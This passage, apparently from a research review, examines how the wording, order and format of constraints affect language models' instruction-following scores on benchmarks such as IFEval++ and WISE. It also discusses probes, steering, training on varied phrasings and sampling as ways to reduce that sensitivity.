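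GPT-5's results suggest that few of the rephrased prompts are impossible. It passed the original and all three rephrasings in 489 of the 541 cases, so at most 52 cases can contain a rephrased prompt that no response could pass. GPT-5 also failed the original in 22 of those 52. The 5.5 points calculated earlier already include any faulty rephrasings, so these can only reduce the part of GPT-5's drop that is due to wording.

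### What remains for rewording

Even the losses on rephrased prompts are not necessarily caused by phrasing, because a model that had to pass the same prompt four times would lose some cases too. Dong and colleagues give results for ten runs but not for four. A rough estimate is possible if each prompt has its own probability of passing and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve often used for this purpose. With parameters $a$ and $b$, the expected share of prompts that pass in all $k$ runs is

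$$\text{pass}^k=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{a+i}{a+b+i}.$$

Choosing $a$ and $b$ to match a model's accuracy at $k=1$ and its pass^10 at $k=10$ gives an estimate for $k=4$. Both kinds of result are available for two models:

| Model | Same prompt four times (estimate) | Original and three rephrased prompts (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 74.5% |

For both models, three paraphrases lowered the score about as much as three repeats of the original prompt would have, so the paraphrases had no detectable effect beyond ordinary variation. Llama scored 80.0% with added constraints and 80.6% with changed ones, well below the estimate for repeats, so those changes seem to have made the prompts harder.

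The close match is partly luck, since the estimate depends on the shape of the curve and treats greedy accuracy as accuracy at temperature 1. Whatever the curve's shape, passing all four runs can't be harder than passing all ten, so Llama's figure for four repeats must be at least 85.6%, or no more than 3.3 points below the result for rephrased prompts. The difference in decoding is a bigger concern. If greedy decoding is steadier than sampling at temperature 1, ordinary variation would explain less of the loss on rephrased prompts, and wording could explain more.

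Rewording alone could therefore account for at most about 3 points of the IFEval++ drop for Llama, 5.5 for GPT-5 and 11 for Qwen3-4B, and for Llama and Qwen3-4B its effect may be close to zero. These limits apply only to the kind of rewording in IFEval++. The paraphrasing instructions called for natural phrasing, and for normal sentence casing even in requirements about capitals. Few of the paraphrases are likely to resemble "do not write fewer than 400 words", let alone "avoid using any number of words other than 400", so IFEval++ can't show whether models cope with sentences like those.

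## Experiments that change only the wording of a constraint

The rephrased prompts in IFEval++ lowered scores only a little, but they used ordinary sentences and reworded both the request and the constraint. WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation) keeps the request word for word and rewrites only the constraint, sometimes as a sentence few people would write. Zhan and colleagues found much larger effects with this method.

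### One requirement in six sentences

WISE has 100 short requests, such as "Name the largest planet in the solar system", each with a fixed target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. It adds a sentence stating the target and runs each request with each wording of that sentence three times per model, which gives 300 responses per model for each wording. A response passes only if its word count exactly matches the target.

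They tested 13 models in June 2026, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose saved responses were only about three words long even when the target was 12. The researchers couldn't rule out that their own software had saved only part of each response. These are the results for the other 11 models:

| Sentence | Compliance | Difference from the first sentence, in points | Average error in words |
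|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | – | 0.71 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | −10.4 | 1.00 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | −8.6 | 0.91 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | −20.5 | 2.96 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | −2.6 | 0.83 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | +0.7 | 0.67 |

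Zhan and colleagues summarise such results with three measures. Let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be the compliance rates under the $k$ wordings in a set. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{c_1+\dots+c_k}{k},\qquad \text{worst form}=\min(c_1,\dots,c_k),\qquad \text{wording gap}=\max(c_1,\dots,c_k)-\min(c_1,\dots,c_k).$$

For the six sentences, mean compliance is 255.2 ÷ 6 = 42.5%. Worst-form compliance is 28.9%, and the wording gap is 50.1 − 28.9 = 21.2 points. Adding a sentence can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged, so gaps from different sets aren't comparable. WISE is therefore intended for reporting results on a stated set of wordings, not as a leaderboard of worst cases.

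The 20.5-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of 12.9 to 29.0 points. It remains statistically significant after a correction for testing several sentences at once, as do the smaller drops for "do not use" and "never use". The last two sentences in the table are also negative, but their results don't differ reliably from the first sentence's.

The effect of wording differs greatly between models, which the combined figures don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 54.7% of the time with "answer using exactly" and 4.7% with "avoid using any number of words other than". With the same change, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 82.3% to 79.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some models did better with a negative wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.3% with "answer using exactly" and 67.0% with "never use more or fewer than". The wording gap averages 25 points when calculated separately for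 each model.

### Negation, length and the position of the number

The avoidance sentence is negative, but it is also longer than "answer using exactly N words" and ends with its number. To separate the effects of these features, Zhan and colleagues wrote two additional positive sentences and tested them on nine of the models.

| Sentence | All nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
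| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9% | 80.7% | 51.7% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% | 64.3% | 46.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% | 83.0% | 27.7% |

A positive sentence with the number at the end lowered compliance by 18.2 points, almost as much as the avoidance sentence did, so negation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that several features of a sentence together affect compliance, including its length and the position of the number.

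The near tie between the last two sentences depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.8, which did best with the avoidance sentence and worst with the late number. The other eight models combined scored 9 points lower with avoidance wording than with the late number, and seven of those eight did worse with it. Avoidance wording itself probably lowers compliance somewhat for most of these models.

### Which sentences do worst

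Four more ways of telling a model to avoid or exclude other lengths all reduced compliance when tested on the same 11 models as in the first experiment. The original sentence scored 49.2% when rerun, so the baseline was stable.

| Sentence | Compliance | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
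| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% | 40.1% | 34.6% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |

Some errors are a single extra word. Asked for the largest planet in five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet" when given the first sentence and "Jupiter is the largest planet here" when given an avoidance sentence. Other errors are much larger. With "use no word count except N", 9.3% of responses had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% with the first sentence.

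Across these experiments, Zhan and colleagues tried 12 sentences. Sorting them by how they state the number separates the results better than sorting them into positive and negative. These ranges come from the published scores of the nine models that ran all 12:

| How the sentence gives the target | Sentences | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly N words" | 4 | 48–55% |
| "N words", without "exactly" | 4 | 39–45% |
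| The number comes last, with no "words" after it | 4 | 22–37% |

The groups don't overlap. Two of the four sentences with "exactly N words" are negative, including "do not fail to answer", yet both score close to the plain instruction. The lowest-scoring group contains a positive sentence. This pattern was found after the results were known and rests on 12 sentences, so it needs a test on new ones. The runs also took place at different times. DeepSeek Chat's score for the plain instruction was 36.3% in the first experiment and 49.3% in the one with the longer positive sentences, so something other than wording can move one model's score by 13 points.

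### Changes in ranking

With "use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. Compared with the plain instruction, 13 of the 54 pairs of models that didn't tie (24.1%) swapped order. The other avoidance sentences reversed between 7.4% and 18.5% of pairs.

Some of those swaps are due to chance, because five of the 11 models scored within 5 points of one another on the plain instruction. When the researchers ran that instruction twice on the same models, five of the 55 pairs of models (9.1%) swapped order even though the wording was the same. The sentence with the fewest reversals, "avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", therefore changed the ranking no more than a repeat run did, but 13 reversals is well above that level.

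### Whether people read the sentences the same way

To check what their sentences meant to people, Zhan and colleagues showed five annotators the plain instruction and the five avoidance and exclusion sentences from the second experiment, each with all four targets. The annotators always agreed that "your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet this wording lowered the models' compliance by 12.2 points. The other avoidance sentences got 90% to 95% agreement.

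Much of the disagreement looks like carelessness. For example, one annotator judged that an avoidance sentence required an exact count for three of the targets but not the fourth, although only the number had changed. The annotators didn't check "do not use more or fewer than N words", "never use more or fewer than N words" or the two negative sentences that did well, although the meaning of these seems clear enough. They also judged only what the sentences meant and didn't write answers themselves, so it's unknown whether people would make more mistakes under the awkward wordings too.

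### Keywords, ranges and JSON

To find out whether wording matters for other constraints, the researchers compared a positive, a direct negative and an avoidance version of three more requirements. These results are for six models that don't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8:

| Requirement | Positive | Direct negative | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
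| Answer in 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Answer in JSON with certain fields and nothing else | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Most of the extra keyword failures were responses that left the word out. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3% under avoidance wording, while compliance barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had collapsed on exact word counts. The models may have read an instruction to avoid using the word any other number of times as an instruction to avoid the word. The human check covered only word counts, so it doesn't show whether people would also find the keyword sentences confusing.

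The range of 8 to 12 words allowed small errors, and wording had less effect. The drop for the direct negative could be due to chance.

On JSON, the avoidance version did best overall, but that was almost entirely due to GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. The other five models averaged 14.3% with the positive version and 13.7% with avoidance. Most failures were responses the checker couldn't parse, and in the published examples the JSON looks fine but has markdown code markers around it. A user would probably have accepted many of these responses. The test therefore measures whether a phrase discourages models from adding the markers more than it measures whether they can write JSON.

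### Paraphrase in long scheduling problems

In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tested wording on much longer prompts and found smaller effects. Each prompt describes a scheduling problem, such as assigning nurses to shifts or jobs to machines, often with hundreds of constraints, and a program checks the model's schedule. The researchers wrote 470 problems in a plain version and changed one feature at a time: the order of the constraints, the theme (e.g. film scenes instead of factory jobs) or the phrasing. The sentences came from templates, so the underlying problem stayed the same, and two annotators found no errors of meaning in a sample of 100.

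The violation rate is the number of hard constraints (rules that a valid schedule must obey) broken per assignment in the schedule. The median rate for the plain version was 0.132. Paraphrasing changed the rate by a median of 0.031, or about three violations per 100 assignments, and reordering the constraints changed it by 0.045. These figures give the size of the change in either direction, and the increases and decreases largely cancelled out.

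Paraphrasing changed the results by more than the noise level for only one of 13 models, Llama 4 Maverick, while reordering did so for five. But Sharma and Sharma estimated the noise for paraphrasing by comparing different paraphrases of the same problem. A result within the noise therefore means that switching from the plain version to a paraphrase mattered about as much as switching between paraphrases. As they acknowledge, it doesn't mean that wording had no effect. They ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so they didn't measure how much the results would vary with the prompt unchanged.

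A median can also hide large effects on a minority of problems. GPT-5.5's median change was zero for every kind of variation, because it broke no rules on most problems. But when order, theme and phrasing all changed at once, the share of problems for which it produced a valid schedule fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. On one family of project-scheduling problems, the share fell from 82% to 20%. The published medians can't show which of the three changes caused these drops.

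### The order of constraints

Reordering a list of independent constraints leaves every sentence intact and doesn't change which responses comply. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested it with requests that each carried seven constraints of the kinds in IFEval. They first measured how often models met each type of constraint and used the failure rates to rank the types by difficulty. They then scored each order by how closely it ran from hardest to easiest. For $n$ constraints,

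$$\text{CDDI}=\frac{N_{\text{con}}-N_{\text{dis}}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $N_{\text{con}}$ is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first and $N_{\text{dis}}$ is the number with the easier one first. The score is 1 for hardest first and −1 for easiest first. With three constraints in the order hardest, easiest, middle, two pairs are in hard-to-easy order and one isn't, so the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

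Llama 3 8B met 53.3% of the constraints when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first. Most of the gain came from a few types of constraint. Compliance with the required language rose from 28.2% to 67.1%, and compliance with comma bans rose from 23.3% to 53.1%, but compliance with word and sentence limits hardly changed. The share of responses that met all seven constraints rose from 1.95% to 3.5%.

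Order mattered far more when the user gave the constraints one at a time over several turns and the model revised its response after each. Llama 3 8B then met 44.5% of the constraints with the easiest first and 70.7% with the hardest first. The results by type suggest that later revisions undid earlier work. Compliance with content constraints, which are among the easiest, was 16.6% when they came early and 87.2% when they came late. Compliance with length constraints was also higher when they came last (62.6%) than when they came first (44.1%). This experiment goes well beyond rewording because it also changes the model's context at each turn.

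These models are old now, and later findings conflict on whether position matters. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of up to 20 constraints. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models complied more with constraints near the start, while Mixtral, Claude and Gemini models complied more with those near the end. The higher compliance with early constraints may be partly an artefact, because the rate for each position is calculated from every list long enough to reach it. The rate for the first position includes short lists, but the rate for the 18th includes only long ones, on which nearly all the models did worse. This bias works against late constraints, so the higher compliance with late constraints in the other three models is more convincing.

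By contrast, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) compared positions within lists of the same length, using lists of two to 12 constraints in random order. Position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models complied, and its effect changed direction from one list length to another. This may be compatible with Zeng and colleagues' results. In their experiment, models followed some types of constraint more often when they came early and others when they came late, and random ordering would average such differences away.

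### Examples, lists and running text

Users can also state constraints in a list, work them into the running text of the request, or show the model examples of responses that meet them. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 400 prompts of each kind. Accuracy averaged 63% across the models with examples, 57% with a list and 52% with running text.

Each prompt appeared in only one format, so the comparison isn't matched. Random assignment should have made the three groups similar in difficulty, but with 400 prompts in each, some of the 5-point difference between lists and running text could come from differences between the prompts. Examples had a larger advantage, but each of those prompts included three question-and-answer pairs with the same types of constraint, which added information as well as changing the wording.

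Format may matter less for constraints that are hard to follow for other reasons. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of code-writing prompts, found that compliance was 9.3 points lower for constraints that went against models' usual coding habits, regardless of how the prompt encoded them.

### Why WISE finds larger effects than IFEval++

The all-pass rule in IFEval++ can't explain the difference, because it should make wording effects look larger than WISE's average compliance rates do.

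One likely reason is that any edit to a prompt can slightly change the response, and when the target is an exact word count, one extra word is a failure. The wording "Do not use more or fewer than N words" increased the average error by only 0.29 words but cut compliance by 10.4 points. Many of IFEval's constraints set a minimum or a maximum instead. A post that grows from 500 to 530 words still satisfies "at least 400 words".

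WISE's models also had more room to move in both directions, since they complied only about half the time even with the plain instruction. Comparing odds (the ratio of passes to failures) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The avoidance sentence in the first experiment reduced the odds from 0.98 to 0.41, a factor of 2.4. Reducing the odds by the same factor from GPT-5's 95.9% on IFEval gives

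$$\frac{0.959/0.041}{2.4}\approx 9.7,\qquad \frac{9.7}{1+9.7}\approx 90.7\%,$$

a drop of about 5 points instead of 21. The range test fits this explanation. Avoidance wording lowered six models' compliance by 8.8 points when they started near 90%, but the same six lost 24.6 points on exact counts, where they started at 47.2%.

A high starting score is only part of the explanation, though. The same reduction in odds would take Llama 3.3 70B from 92.1% on IFEval to about 83%, but it complied with the paraphrases at least 88.9% of the time. The wording of the paraphrases probably explains much of the remaining difference. Dong and colleagues' published paraphrase of the sleep prompt still contains "at least 400 words", and the WISE sentences that kept "exactly N words" also reduced compliance only slightly.

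Zhan and colleagues wrote their sentences by hand to cover a range of constructions, so we don't know how often each one occurs in real prompts. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in software, reports that 31% contain at least one negative instruction, though these make up only 7% of all instructions. But a typical negative instruction forbids something, whereas WISE uses negation to state a target, and it's hard to imagine many developers writing "use no word count except 8". The positive sentence with the number at the end is much more natural, and it still lowered scores by 18 points, so unusual phrasing isn't the only problem.

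Reasoning may also contribute. GPT-5 reasoned before answering the IFEval++ prompts, but GPT-5.5 had its reasoning switched off in WISE. A model that can draft an answer and count the words might well do better under every wording. This can't be the main reason, because Llama 3.3 70B doesn't reason and handled paraphrases well. Reasoning doesn't guarantee stability either, as *RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's score fell notably on 600 paraphrases of 200 IFEval prompts.

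To measure how much each factor matters, researchers could put WISE's awkward constructions into IFEval's prompts and, separately, test natural paraphrases of WISE's exact-word-count constraints, running every version several times on the same models.

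## Why wording may change compliance and what reduces the effect

The WISE results show that rephrasing a constraint can lower compliance, but they don't explain why. Most research on causes compares finished models or looks for signals that accompany success, which rarely establishes the cause. Training experiments are more informative because researchers can change only the wording in the training data and measure the effect. The clearest one comes from a project that taught language models to write short tunes.

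### Training on one wording

In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) had models write melodies in ABC notation, a plain-text format for music. The prompts set constraints such as a key, a number of bars or a maximum jump between notes, and a program checked each one. Training worked much like IF-RLVR, with the results of these checks as the reward. Every training prompt came from a fixed template, so a request for A minor always used the sentence "the tune must be in A minor".

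Liu and Tang then reworded the constraints in 400 test prompts and changed nothing else. The A minor sentence became "Compose the melody in the key of A minor", and a limit of an octave became a limit of 12 semitones, which is the same distance. No model had been trained on the new sentences. Each prompt had one to three constraints, and a tune had to meet all of them to pass.

| Model | Passes, original wording | Passes, new wording | Change in points |
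|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 65 of 400 | 45 of 400 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, one wording | 360 | 311 | −12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, one wording, reward only for meeting every constraint | 341 | 322 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, one wording | 324 | 315 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, three wordings | 326 | 319 | −1.8 |

The second and last rows give the fair comparison, because both models started from the same checkpoint and had the same reward and number of training updates. One was trained on a single wording of each constraint and the other on three. The model trained on one wording lost 12.3 points on the new sentences, while the model trained on three lost 1.8, a drop that could easily be chance. Liu and Tang conclude that the sensitivity comes from the training data.

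That is good evidence that narrow training can make a model depend on particular sentences. Training on three wordings was a weaker remedy than the shrinking gap suggests. It produced only eight more passes on the new sentences and 34 fewer on the original ones, so the gap closed mostly because the model did worse on the original wording. On a separate test with one to four constraints per prompt, the score fell from 80.7% to 74.0%. The paper's text gives this drop as 5.7 points instead of 6.7, apparently because it starts from the 79.7% in the abstract. Both models had 300 updates, so the second got less practice with each sentence. Longer training might recover some of the loss, but nobody has tested that.

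Narrow training doesn't always have this effect, since two other models trained on one wording lost less than the untrained model did. Liu and Tang argue that the loss grows with the amount of training on one wording, but these two had the same number of updates on the same template as the most affected model. Percentage points are a poor way to compare a model that starts at 16% with one that starts at 90%, so odds are more useful here. Rewording divided the untrained model's odds by 1.5, the most affected model's by 2.6, and the other two models' by 1.4 and 1.2.

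Some of the smaller changes may be noise. When Liu and Tang ran an earlier model twice on identical prompts at temperature zero, 17% to 22% of the verdicts changed and overall test scores moved by four or five points. Noise can't explain the 12-point drop, since 54 prompts went from pass to fail and only five went the other way.

They also wrote 60 requests in the style of an ordinary user, with phrases like "bring it home on C" for a tune that should end on that note. The model that had lost 12.3 points dropped from 43 passes to 35. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward, which had seemed fairly robust, dropped from 42 to 27. So more than one of these models depended on the template, and a single set of paraphrases wasn't enough to show it.

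### Fine-tuning on rewritten prompts

Dong and colleagues tried a similar remedy for IFEval++. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, training it to imitate example responses, on two datasets for 312 steps each. One was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The other contained 6,623 new cousin prompts, with responses that Llama 3.3 70B generated and that passed the checkers.

Training on Alpaca slightly lowered reliable@10, while training on the cousin prompts raised it from 34.8% to more than 45% after 200 steps. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that closely related examples improve reliability more than a large amount of general data does.

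The comparison can't show that varied wording was responsible. The researchers derived the new prompts from the same 541 IFEval prompts used in the test and removed only exact duplicates, so the model was trained on slightly altered versions of the test's requests. It was also trained on responses that a program had checked. Only 2,303 of the new prompts were rephrasings, while the rest added a constraint or changed the constraint or task. A better control would use the same requests and the same number of checked responses, but word each request only one way. Liu and Tang's experiment has that kind of control, so it is better evidence about wording, despite its unusual subject.

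### Signals inside the model

Another line of research looks at what happens inside a model before it starts to answer. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from those numbers. To predict compliance, researchers collect hidden states from prompts that the model followed and prompts that it didn't, then fit

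$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of compliance, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are what the fitting has to find. The weights define a direction: moving $h$ that way raises the prediction.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, found a direction in the model's representation of the prompt that predicted compliance on tasks they hadn't used to find it, though not on new types of instruction. They report that this direction is more closely related to how a prompt is phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction is. This fits the idea that some phrasings put a model in a state where it is more likely to comply.

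Besides using this direction to predict compliance, they changed the representations along it. Compliance rose more than it did after random changes, and response quality didn't suffer. This shows that the direction influences compliance, but not that awkward wording lowers compliance through the same mechanism. To test that, researchers would need to reword a constraint, measure how far the representation moves along the direction, and check whether moving it back restores compliance.

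Dong and colleagues compared a probe with two simpler predictors on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fitted the probe to the hidden state at the last token of each of 400 prompts and tested it on 1,200 others, half of which the model had followed. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen followed prompt than to a randomly chosen failed one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

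| Predictor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence, from 0 to 9 | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity, or how surprising the model finds the prompt's text | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Linear probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

Asking the model whether it will succeed is nearly useless. The perplexity result is evidence against the simple theory that models fail on unfamiliar text. It doesn't rule the theory out for sentences as strange as "use no word count except N", because the IFEval++ prompts mostly use normal phrasing and perplexity is measured over the whole prompt, including the request.

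The probe's 0.76 also needs careful interpretation. Models fail far more often at writing in capitals than at adding a title, so a probe could beat chance just by recognising the type of constraint, without picking up anything about wording. The probe's training and test prompts didn't overlap, but it is unclear from the description whether versions of the same test case could appear in both sets. The researchers also used the test results to pick the best layer, which probably inflates the score slightly.

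Dong and colleagues had hoped that a system could write several versions of a request and use predictions like these to send the one most likely to work. That requires ranking versions of the same request, but their AUROC measures ranking across all kinds of requests. They also say that the probes are far from reliable. In a companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), Heo, Xiong and colleagues likewise found that internal states gave somewhat better estimates of uncertainty than existing methods but were still inadequate in complex cases. For exact word counts, writing "exactly N words" is a simpler precaution.

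### Steering without relying on the sentence

If the phrasing matters because it leaves the model in the wrong internal state, one could try to set that state directly. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, did this for individual constraints. They ran many requests with and without a given instruction, such as "answer in lower case", and averaged the difference in hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

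$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i\right),$$

where $h_i^{+}$ comes from request $i$ with the instruction and $h_i$ from the same request without it. Adding a scaled version of $v$ at one layer while the model writes should push it towards obeying, whatever the prompt contains.

Steering was tested on four small models with 163 IFEval prompts about format, including the language and letter case of the response. When the instruction was deleted from the prompt, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. The written instruction alone produced 60% to 90% compliance, so the steering vectors carry some of the instruction's meaning, but much less than the sentence itself. When the instruction was present, steering noticeably improved compliance for only two of the four models.

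Stolfo and colleagues didn't test whether steering reduces the difference in compliance between wordings. It might, because the added vector is the same however the user phrases the constraint. But steering requires identifying the constraint before choosing a vector, and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

### Habits that compete with the request

A model might also understand a demand and still fall back on what its training usually rewarded. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They cover eight types of request that go against normal practice, such as giving ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs, or answering ten easy questions but getting only five right. LLM judges grade the answers. After the researchers chose a suitable judge for each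 type and tuned the prompts, the judges' grades matched expert-checked verdicts 98% of the time.

These are some of the English scores:

| Model | All eight types | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberate wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 73.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
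| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval among the models compared but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. The researchers call this cognitive inertia and blame fine-tuning data, in which annotators nearly always write correct, tidy answers in standard formats.

This is plausible, but the researchers didn't train a model with and without those conventions to test it. Some of the tasks may simply be hard, since getting exactly five answers wrong requires keeping track of them. The results for code also fit the theory poorly. Writing comments is one of the habits the researchers say training encourages, yet the model with the lowest overall score in the table was the best at leaving them out.

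One of the eight types doesn't really test obedience. In its published example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The model is supposed to object, although the user never asked it to check the options.

All of these questions change the demand itself, so none of them measures rewording. Habits would matter for rewording if some phrases were better than others at overriding them. In the WISE JSON test, the avoidance wording may have reduced GPT-4o mini's habit of adding code markers, but the other models barely changed on average, so this is weak evidence at most. A proper test would phrase each constraint in several ways and check whether wording matters more for constraints that don't fit a model's habits than for those that do.

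### More reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers may also reduce the effect. On *Inverse IFEval*, Qwen3-235B Thinking beat the Instruct version by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese, but the two versions' training may differ in other ways. A cleaner comparison used a single ByteDance model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, and changed only its reasoning mode. The model did best with reasoning on. On the Chinese questions, it did worse when it could decide when to reason than when reasoning was off.

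On IFEval++, more reasoning usually improved reliability but reduced it for Qwen3-32B. Dong and colleagues suggest that unsuitable reasoning patterns can do harm, but they do not identify which patterns caused the drop. This remedy therefore needs testing on the specific model before anyone relies on it.

Neither study shows that reasoning reduces sensitivity to wording in particular. Reliable@10 also rises if a model gets better at counting words or coping with extra constraints. Running the WISE sentences on one model with reasoning on and off would separate these effects if researchers compared the wording gap as well as average compliance.

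Dong and colleagues tried a system message telling the model that it was highly skilled at following instructions. This takes less compute than reasoning, but it didn't improve reliability. Some system messages that described an unrelated persona for the model to serve, such as a finance manager interested in inventory accounting, lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

### Sampling until a response passes

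The most effective remedy that Dong and colleagues tested was to generate several responses and keep one that passes the checker. If a model passes a prompt with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ responses passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.7$, three attempts raise the chance of success from 70% to 97.3%. The effect on an all-pass score is much larger. If all ten versions had a 70% chance of success per attempt and their results were independent, the chance of passing all of them would rise from 2.8% with one attempt each to 76% with three.

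The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and counted a test case as a success if each of its ten versions had at least one passing response. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both exceeded Llama 3.3 70B's single-sample score of 71.0%. Gains levelled off at around 12 samples. The formula predicts this because, once the easier prompts are solved, the model almost never gets the remaining ones right. At $p=0.01$, at least one of 12 attempts passes only 11% of the time.

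Sampling multiple attempts also helped with music. With eight attempts per prompt, Liu and Tang's model trained on one wording rose from 80.7% to 89.7% on the mixed test, and the untrained model rose from 16.0% to 39.3%. Even with 64 attempts, the untrained model reached 63.7%, which is lower than the trained model's score with one attempt.

Sampling several responses can narrow the wording gap, but a few extra samples aren't enough when a model nearly always fails with the worse wording. In WISE, compliance across 11 models was 49.5% with the plain instruction and 28.9% with "avoid using any number of words other than N". If every prompt had exactly those odds, the chance of complying at least once in 12 attempts would be nearly 100% with the plain instruction and about 98% with the other, leaving almost no gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 54.7% and 4.7% of the time. The same calculation gives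 nearly 100% and 44%, so its gap would grow from 50 points to 56. Real results would differ from these estimates because some prompts are harder than others.

A larger problem is recognising the passing response. This is easy in IFEval++ because every prompt comes with a checker and its settings, but most real requests come without them. No short program can pick out the funniest of 12 speeches, and an LLM judge might choose the wrong one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be hard to extend to areas without a suitable way to select responses.

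Even for word limits and banned commas, a real system would first have to find the constraints in the user's message. Dong and colleagues suggest using a language model to extract them and code to check them, but that model also has to interpret the user's phrasing. If it interprets "do not write fewer than 400 words" as a maximum, the system will keep generating responses until it finds one that is too short. Selecting responses that pass the checks can also favour bad answers, such as the one-word reply "config".

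## What the scores can and cannot show about real use

If a model passes 95% of IFEval's prompts, a developer can expect it to obey about 95% of the formatting rules in her product only by assuming that her users set constraints like the test's, in similar conditions and wordings. If the product also has safety rules, she may be assuming that a model that obeys word limits will obey those too. Researchers have checked some of these assumptions, often with graders less exact than IFEval's.

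### The constraints people write

For *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) took constraints from real conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models. They kept the first message of each conversation and removed coding tasks, toxic messages and anything not in English. One language model picked out the messages that placed constraints on the response, and another split each message into a list of constraints. This produced 7,523 tasks with an average of 3.25 constraints each.

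One user asked for a 16-line poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted. It had to mention his black spots and give his new owners at least two lines of dialogue. A short program can count the lines, but a reader has to check the dialogue. The most common constraints in the collection concern what to include, avoid or emphasise. Others concern tone, persona or quality, which IFEval doesn't test.

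The researchers tested 14 models and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each response met each constraint. Even strong models such as Llama 3.3 70B missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of tasks. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of IFEval's prompts.

Part of that difference comes from the number of constraints, which averages about 1.5 per prompt in IFEval. If Llama met each constraint independently at the rate its IFEval score implies, it would complete about 84% of tasks with 3.25 constraints. That accounts for roughly 8 of the 17 to 22 points. The rest could come from harder constraints or from the judge.

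Length was the hardest category, especially requests for an exact number of words. This fits the WISE results, but the set-up probably exaggerated the problem. The researchers capped responses at 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so requests for longer texts were almost certain to fail. They also used a language model to judge lengths that a program could have counted.

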